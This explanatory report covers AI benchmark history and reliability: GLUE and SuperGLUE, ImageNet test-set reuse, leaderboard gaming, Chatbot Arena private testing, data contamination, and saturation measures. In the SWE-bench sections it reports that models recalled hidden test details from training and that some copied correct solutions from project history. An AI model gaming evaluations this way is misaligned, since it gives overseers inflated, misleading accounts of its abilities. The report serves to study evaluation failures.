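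Few examples in MultiNLI's training set penalised BERT for using the word-overlap shortcut, since 2,158 fit it and only 261 contradict it. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT got nearly all of HANS right. Some of this gain came from memorising patterns, because BERT still failed on some sentence types that they held back from training. But its score on MultiNLI's own test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent, so the improvement would hardly have changed its GLUE score.

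### Thirty proposals, eight tasks

GLUE's makers responded with SuperGLUE, a new collection of tasks in the same style. They asked language researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Each task had to test understanding of English text and be too hard for current systems but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. It also needed an automatic score that agreed with human judgement, public training data, a fairly simple format and a licence that allowed reuse.

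SuperGLUE then tested the remaining candidate tasks on BERT and on people, and dropped those where people outscored BERT by too little. One rejected task asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. BERT got 91.9 per cent right and people got 84. SuperGLUE dropped other tasks because people could not do them well without long training.

The organisers selected eight tasks for SuperGLUE, two of them from GLUE. They limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month to make it harder to tune a program to the hidden answers. Their best baseline, BERT with some extra training, averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people.

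Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and by 6 January 2021 several DeBERTa models combined had scored 90.3. The scores for each task come from *DeBERTa* (2020), again averaged where a task has two measures.

| Task | Test examples | People | DeBERTa, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 3,245 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Is the writer committed to a claim? (CB) | 250 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
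| Pick the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 500 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Mark every correct answer about a paragraph (MultiRC) | 1,800 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Fill in the missing name in a news item (ReCoRD) | 10,000 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Inference (RTE) | 300 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Does a word have the same sense twice? (WiC) | 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 146 | 100.0 | 95.9 |

People still outscored DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's higher average came from MultiRC, and without that task people would average 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. The human score for MultiRC is also doubtful. People marked the complete set of correct answers for only 51.9 per cent of the questions, and the estimate is based on only part of the test set.

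DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead over the human average could also be due to chance. The human score on BoolQ comes from a random sample of 100 questions, and that sampling alone could move the human average by about 0.8 points in either direction. DeBERTa's developers called the result a milestone but wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

### Why the harder test lasted only 20 months

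When SuperGLUE launched, BERT scored 18.3 points below humans on it, a gap only slightly wider than the 17.1 points GLUE had started with. BERT was also no longer the best model, as XLNet already led it by about eight points on GLUE. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that was essentially BERT with more training on more text, scored 84.6 on SuperGLUE, closing over 70 per cent of the gap.

The rules for choosing tasks probably shortened SuperGLUE's life too. They excluded specialist knowledge, most tasks that require a written answer, and anything that most educated people couldn't do. The remaining tasks mostly involved short English texts with a few possible answers, and pre-training already worked well on those. Wang and colleagues expected that real progress would take "substantive innovations" in several areas of machine learning. DeBERTa had a new design, but its developers say it passed the human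 score because they made the model larger, with 1.5 billion parameters.

SQuAD, another language test, had a similar history. It asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and programs took 25 months to pass the human score, according to the AI Index (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University. A new version added more than 50,000 questions that the passages don't answer, and programs passed the human score on that version in ten months.

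For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people who work on language processing. One remembered about 20 years of steady progress on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, whereas models now reach the top of most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. When asked what it meant to "solve" a problem, most said that a dataset could be solved but the underlying problem rarely or never could.

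These histories don't show how much keeping GLUE's format contributed to how quickly SuperGLUE was overtaken, and how much faster-growing models did. SuperGLUE outlasted GLUE by several months even though models were improving quickly, so replacing GLUE gained some time.

### Four criteria for a sound test

Bowman, who worked on both benchmarks, later argued that difficulty was the wrong thing to aim for. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) reject simply collecting questions that current models get wrong, because a new model can then reach the top by making different mistakes instead of fewer. They propose that a benchmark should be valid, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences, and discourage socially biased models. In their view, no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all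 four criteria.

GLUE was a poor measure of language understanding. In MultiNLI, one of its tasks, models could score well by using clues in the hypothesis, and their scores barely changed when they were trained to fix the failures that the HANS test set had exposed. SuperGLUE dropped MultiNLI, but Bowman and Dahl point to ample evidence that systems at the top of such leaderboards could still fail simple tests of the same skills.

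To have reliable labels, a benchmark must avoid careless mistakes and deal openly with questions on which reasonable people disagree. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20 per cent of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. A program can learn which answer most people give to such questions and so outscore any one person, which makes "superhuman" results misleading. GLUE's Quora labels look weak by this standard. SuperGLUE was better in places. Its CB task, for instance, includes only examples on which more than 80 per cent of the labellers agreed.

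As scores rise, test sets need to be larger to detect the smaller improvements that remain. A few thousand examples are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 per cent. Bowman and Dahl write that detecting one from 98 to 98.1 takes a hundred times as many. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor of about 12, but even that means tens of thousands of examples, and SuperGLUE's largest test set has 10,000. Four of its eight tasks have 500 or fewer. DeBERTa's 95.9 per cent on the pronoun puzzles means it made six errors, so one more or one fewer would move the task score by 0.7 points. Larger tests are expensive. Bowman and Dahl's optimistic estimate is that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

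GLUE had no test for social bias. SuperGLUE added Winogender, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun and counts how often a program gives the same answer to both. A program that always gives the same answer would be perfectly consistent, so the test also reports accuracy. Users had to run Winogender before they could see any other test result, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores, including DeBERTa's, left the Winogender result out. That result did not count towards the average, so a team could omit an unflattering one without lowering its rank.

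## Does competing on the same test for years spoil it?

Years of competition on one test can inflate its scores, but researchers have found less inflation than theory led them to fear. When a team rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019, every model did worse on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and heavy reuse of the old photographs was probably not the main cause of the drop. That result depended on conditions that often don't hold for language models. Their developers train on web text that may contain the test, and some privately test dozens of versions before publishing one score.

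### The damage that reuse could do

Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of scores that comes from repeatedly choosing models by their results on the same test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that once information from a test set has reached the person building the model, the set can never be a true test set again. Hardt and Recht likewise write that test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

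*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack that involves no learning to show how bad the inflation can get. In a contest that asks yes-or-no questions and ranks entrants on 4,000 hidden answers, an entrant submits several hundred lists of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50 per cent. The final entry answers each question the way most of the kept lists did. On average, the kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

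By a rough calculation, 400 random lists would produce a final entry that scores about 57 per cent on those 4,000 questions and 50 per cent on any others. With k submissions and n test questions, the inflation grows as √(k/n), much faster than the √(log k / n) for models chosen in advance.

### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this kind of inflation in practice. They rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, the set used in most papers to develop and compare models. They collected new photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge them under nearly the original instructions.

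At least ten workers again judged each photograph. The researchers mixed in some of the original images to measure how often workers picked them, then chose new images that workers picked at similar rates. The finished test set had 10,000 images, ten for each category. The researchers also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, an older benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across more than 60 models. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0. In top-5 accuracy, the best model fell from 96 to 90 per cent, about the level of the 2013 contest winner, so the drop equalled roughly five years of progress. But the first-place model fell only to third, the fourth-place model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th.

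To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set, L_S, and on the new one, L_S′, into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_D is the error the model would make over unlimited photographs from the old source, and L_D′ is the same for the new source. The first part is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning models to the old test photographs. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new photographs differ systematically from the old ones. The third is the sampling gap, the effect of chance in which new photographs were drawn. With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by at most about one point in either direction at 95 per cent confidence, and two points at 99.99 per cent, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

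Separating the other two gaps takes many models. If tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their builders had more earlier results to learn from. The researchers found the opposite. Their results for ImageNet lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3 per cent on the old test. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7 per cent on the new one, and the researchers measured 67.0. Because the slope is greater than 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19), each point gained on the old photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. The slope was 1.69 on CIFAR-10, which takes little compute to experiment with and has probably had more tuning.

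Recht and colleagues therefore think the new photographs were simply harder. They tested this by building three versions of the new set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how often workers had to have picked an image for it to be included.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked each one (per cent) | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
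|---|---|---|
| Same mix of shares as the original set | 73 | −11.8 |
| Share of at least 70 per cent | 85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest shares in each category | 93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, and nearly all the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested fell within a range that wide. Workers picked the original photographs 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those in the main new set, so it is puzzling that the new set wasn't a little easier. One possible reason is that ten or so votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers would pick a photograph, so two sets with matching estimates can still differ in difficulty.

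In a simple model, a harder test can lower every score without changing the programs' ranking. Suppose the difficulty d of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and a program with skill s has probability Φ(s − d) of a right answer, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Its accuracy over the whole test is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Raising μ lowers every program's accuracy, but the more skilled program stays ahead.

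In this model a harder test also widens the gaps between strong programs, so there could be a little adaptive overfitting even if the slope is above 1. Recht and colleagues also concede that reuse may have taken roughly the same amount off every program's accuracy. Checking for that would require new test data from exactly the same source as the old.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, divides each hidden test set in two. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the final ranking. Since both parts come from the same source, a large difference between a team's two scores points to overfitting.

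Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private test scores in about a hundred contests. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public scores predicted the private rankings remarkably well, a result that surprised its authors.

Some overfitting does occur. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for a model's best settings, which, like leaderboards, reuse the same data many times, and finds overfitting in about 40 per cent of runs.

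One reason for the small effect may be that competitors submit similar models. In a Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the best 50 entries tended to get the same items wrong, and Recht and colleagues noticed that networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. If a thousand models make nearly the same mistakes, choosing the best of them is more like choosing among a handful, so luck is less likely to decide the winner. ImageNet's thousand categories probably helped too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites a theoretical result that it is harder to overfit by reusing a test set when there are many classes.

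Researchers' habits may also have protected the tests. Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm for contest organisers, the Ladder, that limits what entrants can learn from their scores. For each team it works like this:

1. Fix a step size, for example one percentage point, and start with no best score.
2. Calculate the new entry's error on the hidden answers.
3. If the error beats the team's previous best by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step, and store it as the new best.
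4. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Suppose a team's best error is 20 per cent and the leaderboard shows improvements in one-point steps. If the team's next entry has an error of 19.6, it still sees 20 and can't tell whether the change helped. If the error is 18.7, it sees 19. The displayed error can improve only about a hundred times, however many entries the team sends, so the team learns little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k entries and n test examples, the leaderboard's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for a leaderboard that shows every score in detail.

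Organisers may not know which step size to use, so a second version of the Ladder calculates it from the data. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the team's previous best. This is a lenient standard, with a significance level of roughly 0.15. When Blum and Hardt tested this version against the random-guessing attack with 4,000 hidden answers, its scores stayed within the range expected from chance, while Kaggle's scoring method produced strongly inflated ones.

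The Ladder also does little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest through it, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that researchers who build only on models that clearly beat the previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues consider both similar models and Ladder-like habits as explanations, and say their experiments don't favour either.

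### Rankings carry over better than scores

The rebuilt test set closely imitated the original, so it could not show whether models would rank in the same order on very different pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset with the same number of categories as ImageNet's contest but little else in common. They chose 1,000 nouns that the contest didn't use, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned images from the web. They used a language model to compare each caption with the noun's dictionary definition and kept the closest matches, without checking the labels by hand.

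Earlier studies had mostly tested models trained on ImageNet on other pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt instead trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to designs developed after the contest ended, and gave each the same tuning budget. AlexNet's accuracy was about 40 per cent on ImageNot, compared with 57 on ImageNet, and the best design's was about 60 per cent, compared with 85. But the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each improved on the earlier ones by about the same relative amount.

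Hardt concludes from results like these that benchmarks can reliably rank models but not score them. A model's accuracy depends on details of the dataset, such as how many workers had to agree on a photograph's label, but its rank often doesn't. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the evidence on ImageNet and reached a similar view. They note that the ranking also stays largely the same whether researchers use top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy or a measure that accepts any of several valid labels.

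The evidence is strongest for large differences between models. The nine designs are spread over 28 percentage points on ImageNet, so their stable order is little evidence that two entries 0.2 points apart would also keep their order. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention an earlier study in which rankings did not fully carry over to some small, old datasets. They warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring how capable a model is.

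### Two hundred submissions

Rules that limit feedback work only if entrants obey them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, even with the Ladder, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

ImageNet's organisers ran into this problem in 2015. Their scoring server allowed two submissions a week. In June they announced that a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit about 200 times in roughly six months. They barred the team for a year. Baidu had reported a top-5 error of 4.58 per cent, ahead of Google's 4.82.

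If someone tested 200 equally good, unrelated programs on 100,000 images, the luckiest would score about 0.2 points above its true accuracy. Baidu's entries were presumably variations on a few designs, so the team probably gained less from luck. But 0.2 points would have been most of its lead over Google.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The rules of Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, allowed developers to try many versions of a model. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the gap between two scores gives the expected share of votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Visitors bring new questions every day, so developers can't train on the exact test in advance.

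*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions at once and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. From January to March 2025, it traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

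The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers drew scores from a bell curve whose width they chose. LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena votes, gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning about 51.6 per cent of the time. A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the gain from luck grows only as √(log M / n), for M versions and n votes, and shrinks as new votes come in.

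Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard, where they scored 1,052 and 1,069. As LMArena points out, a 17-point difference is ordinary chance when the margins of error are about 20 points either way. But the leaderboard was so crowded that four other models ranked between the two copies. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

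LMArena thinks that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. It also says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply left out the main point, that companies could keep their worse scores secret. LMArena later promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, until the released model had 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck from the published score, but the public still doesn't see how the other versions did.

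LMArena's figures on luck are the more convincing, since they come from actual votes. But private testing can also help a company by showing it which style of answer Arena visitors prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.

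### When the answers are in the training data

Unlike entrants in ImageNet's main contest, language model developers each choose their own training data, and many of the tests are on the public web. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several ways test material can get into the data. Developers may collect the test itself, a rewording of it, or a dataset derived from it. A filter that looks for exact copies will miss the last two.

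*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how much leaked answers can raise a score. The researchers deliberately trained versions of BART, a small language model from 2019, on public test sets. One version scored 92.0 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, compared with 80.9 for the best model on an established leaderboard. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, it scored 99.9 against 75.7. Accidental leaks will usually add less, but outsiders rarely know how much. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) documents that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training and test data.

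Contamination and faulty questions together undermined SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects written in Python. A model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI, which created this version of the test in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

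Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Others checked for features that were not in the description. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82 faulty tasks, it could score at most about 84 per cent, only three points above the record.

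Some models had apparently learned details of the test in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model named both the setting and the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three leading models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, so part of any new record could come from memory.

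OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026 (The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had still gone from solving 23.3 per cent of the tasks to 80.3 per cent in eight months. They could score that high partly because some of the broken tasks are too easy, with tests that accept an incomplete fix.

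According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models copied the correct solution from the project's own history. The ranking was no more reliable than the scores. When the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points. It overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

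### Train before test

A model can also have an unfair advantage without having seen any test questions. A model trained on many exam-style questions will do better on exams than an equally good model that wasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They don't consider it malpractice, but it distorts comparisons. A summary of their work from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that after they adjusted for it, accuracy rose with scale in the same way for new and old models.

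Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same preparation. They train each model further on the benchmark's training examples, choose the best version using separate validation examples, and then run the test. They tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, including several from GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs. With preparation, it averaged 0.76, or about 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Some of this agreement reflects the models' sizes, which ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, since larger models tend to do better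 at everything. But the sizes were the same in both comparisons, so they don't explain the improvement.

Equal preparation may also give developers less reason to tune their models for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* studies the competition between developers as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, benchmarks that use a similar method, tune-before-test, have exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

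The method takes a lot of computation, however. Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, and they left out any with more than 14 billion parameters, so they did not test it on the largest models. They also used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which many newer tests lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no separate training set. It trains the model on one example from the benchmark, then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made the rankings on two mathematics tests agree much better. Both methods require training the model, which the developers of many leading models don't let outsiders do freely.

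Train before test also measures what a model could do after extra training, whereas most users want to know how it performs as sold, so Zhang and colleagues present it as a complement to ordinary testing. It does not remove contamination either, because the extra training probably won't erase test answers that a model has already memorised.

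## How long do benchmarks stay informative, and what decides it?

Many recent benchmarks for language models stopped separating the best systems within two years, some within months. Tests with more questions and a wider range of difficulty tend to last longer. Older tests are more often saturated, though the trend is weak. The most detailed study of the subject found no sign that keeping test data private helps, but it included only four private tests.

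### Lifespans on record

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is an early survey of how benchmarks age. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using data from Papers With Code, the public catalogue of results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so many apparently fell out of use long before anyone could saturate them.

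Ott and colleagues traced how the best score changed over time on 654 benchmarks with longer histories of results, and sorted the curves by shape. Some benchmarks have several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves, of which 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping. A level curve may mean that scores have reached the test's ceiling, but it can also mean that methods have stalled or that researchers have lost interest. The 241 late jumps show that scores can rise after a long flat stretch. The researchers also estimated that the catalogue held only about a third of all record-setting results, so some curves may look flat because data are missing.

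A benchmark's end is easier to date when an organisation that ranks models drops it. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its combined index of model ability. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, came out in 2024. AIME 2025 takes its questions from a 2025 mathematics contest, so it lasted a year at most.

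GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, lasted longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it as saturated on 4 September 2026, after 34 months. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, puts the end of its usefulness earlier, in the winter of 2025. Artificial Analysis delays changes to keep its index stable, so it can retire a benchmark well after it saturates. GLUE lasted about one year and SuperGLUE about 20 months, so these few cases don't show that benchmarks stop being informative sooner now than they did in 2019.

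### The saturation index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation the same way for every test. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the maximum the test allows. If the top scores are close together but not near that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model could still pull ahead.

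Their index compares the leader's score, s₁, with the score in fifth place, s₅. They chose fifth place because most leaderboards in their sample list only about five to seven recent, strong models. For a test with n questions, the calculation is:

m = n^0.5

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. S is close to 1 when the real gap is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that.

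Suppose the leader scores 0.90 and the fifth model 0.88 on 1,000 questions. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, so the formula treats the test as if it had about 32 questions. That gives a standard error of √((0.09 + 0.1056)/31.6), or 0.079. R is then 0.02/0.079, about 0.25, and S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. If all 1,000 questions count, the standard error falls to 0.014, R rises to 1.43 and S drops to 0.13, which is low saturation.

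The researchers took the square root because their tests ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate the results. The square root is a convention and doesn't estimate how much scores vary by chance. Using it makes the standard error 5.6 times the usual figure for 1,000 questions and about 18 times for 100,000. Some extra allowance is reasonable, since leaderboards also differ in their prompts and scoring, but the researchers didn't measure those differences.

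The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the models answer the same questions. Suppose that, in the example, the leader gets 40 questions right that the fifth model gets wrong, and the fifth model gets 20 right that the leader gets wrong. The standard error of the gap is then only 0.0077. The gap is 2.6 times as large, which would rarely happen by chance. By this calculation, the benchmark still separates the two models, but the calculation requires the results for each question, which a table of total scores doesn't contain.

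Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from the reports that large AI companies publish with their models, and the researchers added others to cover more languages and question types. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high. The researchers then tested how much these results depended on the settings.

| Change to the index | Correlation between the old and new order of benchmarks | Benchmarks that keep the same label (per cent) |
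|---|---|---|
| Compare first place with third, not fifth | 0.92 | 48.3 |
| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3 |
| Count every question in full | 0.92 | 18.3 |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, so the index is useful for comparing how saturated tests are, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their labels when every question counts in full. Counting more questions can only lower S, so at most 29 benchmarks would then be highly saturated, and probably a good deal fewer. Other researchers have already adopted the original settings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses them and adds seven writing benchmarks.

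The labels also fit poorly with ordinary significance testing. At 95 per cent confidence, the gap between the first and fifth models is significant only if R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02 or less. Across most of the range labelled "low saturation", the two models would therefore count as tied.

### What predicted saturation

Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of several factors at once. Greater age and fewer questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

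The result for test size is partly built into the index. A larger n shrinks the standard error, so S falls even if the models' scores stay the same. Building larger tests is still sound advice, but the regression can't show how much they would slow saturation beyond this built-in effect.

The raw figures are weak evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9 per cent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those older than 60 months. The difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive rather than evidence of a law of ageing. The data are also a snapshot, so they show that a five-year-old test is saturated today but not when it became saturated. Benchmarks from company reports were included only if they appeared in at least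 five reports, which probably excluded many short-lived ones.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. Popularity doesn't seem to matter much after adjusting for age. The remaining correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22, which could easily be chance in a sample of 60.

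Several other properties made less difference than the researchers had expected:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed choices, 31 with open answers | No clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Languages | 44 in English only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
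| Known faults or leaks | 40 with, 20 without | Faulty tests more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

Four benchmarks are too few to support the finding on private data, which has attracted attention because it contradicts common advice. Even if exactly two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Keeping a test private mainly guards against memorised answers, so a model that learns the skill will still approach the maximum score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test data in its index to 40 per cent, saying this would prevent gaming.

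The evidence for having experts write the questions is slightly better. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated after long use. But the tests written by paid online workers were older on average, and with so few benchmarks it is hard to separate the effect of age from that of who wrote the questions. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing a test's questions regularly. Their data offer little support for this, since LiveBench, which refreshes its questions, had an S of 0.99, one of the highest values they report.

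### A forecast for Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on a test often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A logistic curve has this shape:

p(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the best score at time t, C is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how fast the score rises. The curve follows from a simple model in which most questions are of medium difficulty and the best system's skill rises at a steady rate.

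The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions contributed by experts in many academic fields. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90 per cent on MMLU. HLE has 2,500 questions with short, checkable answers that a quick internet search shouldn't turn up. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the best score in early 2025 as 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools while answering.

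If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the calculation is easiest in odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. The odds rose from 0.087 (8/92) to 2.88 (74.2/25.8), a factor of 33 in about 22 months. They doubled every 4.4 months on average, giving a k of 0.159 per month. At that rate the best score would reach 90 per cent in about June 2027 and 95 per cent in about November 2027.

However, the two scores come from different conditions, and the tools probably raised the later one. If the tools added ten points, a score without them would not reach 95 per cent until about April 2028.

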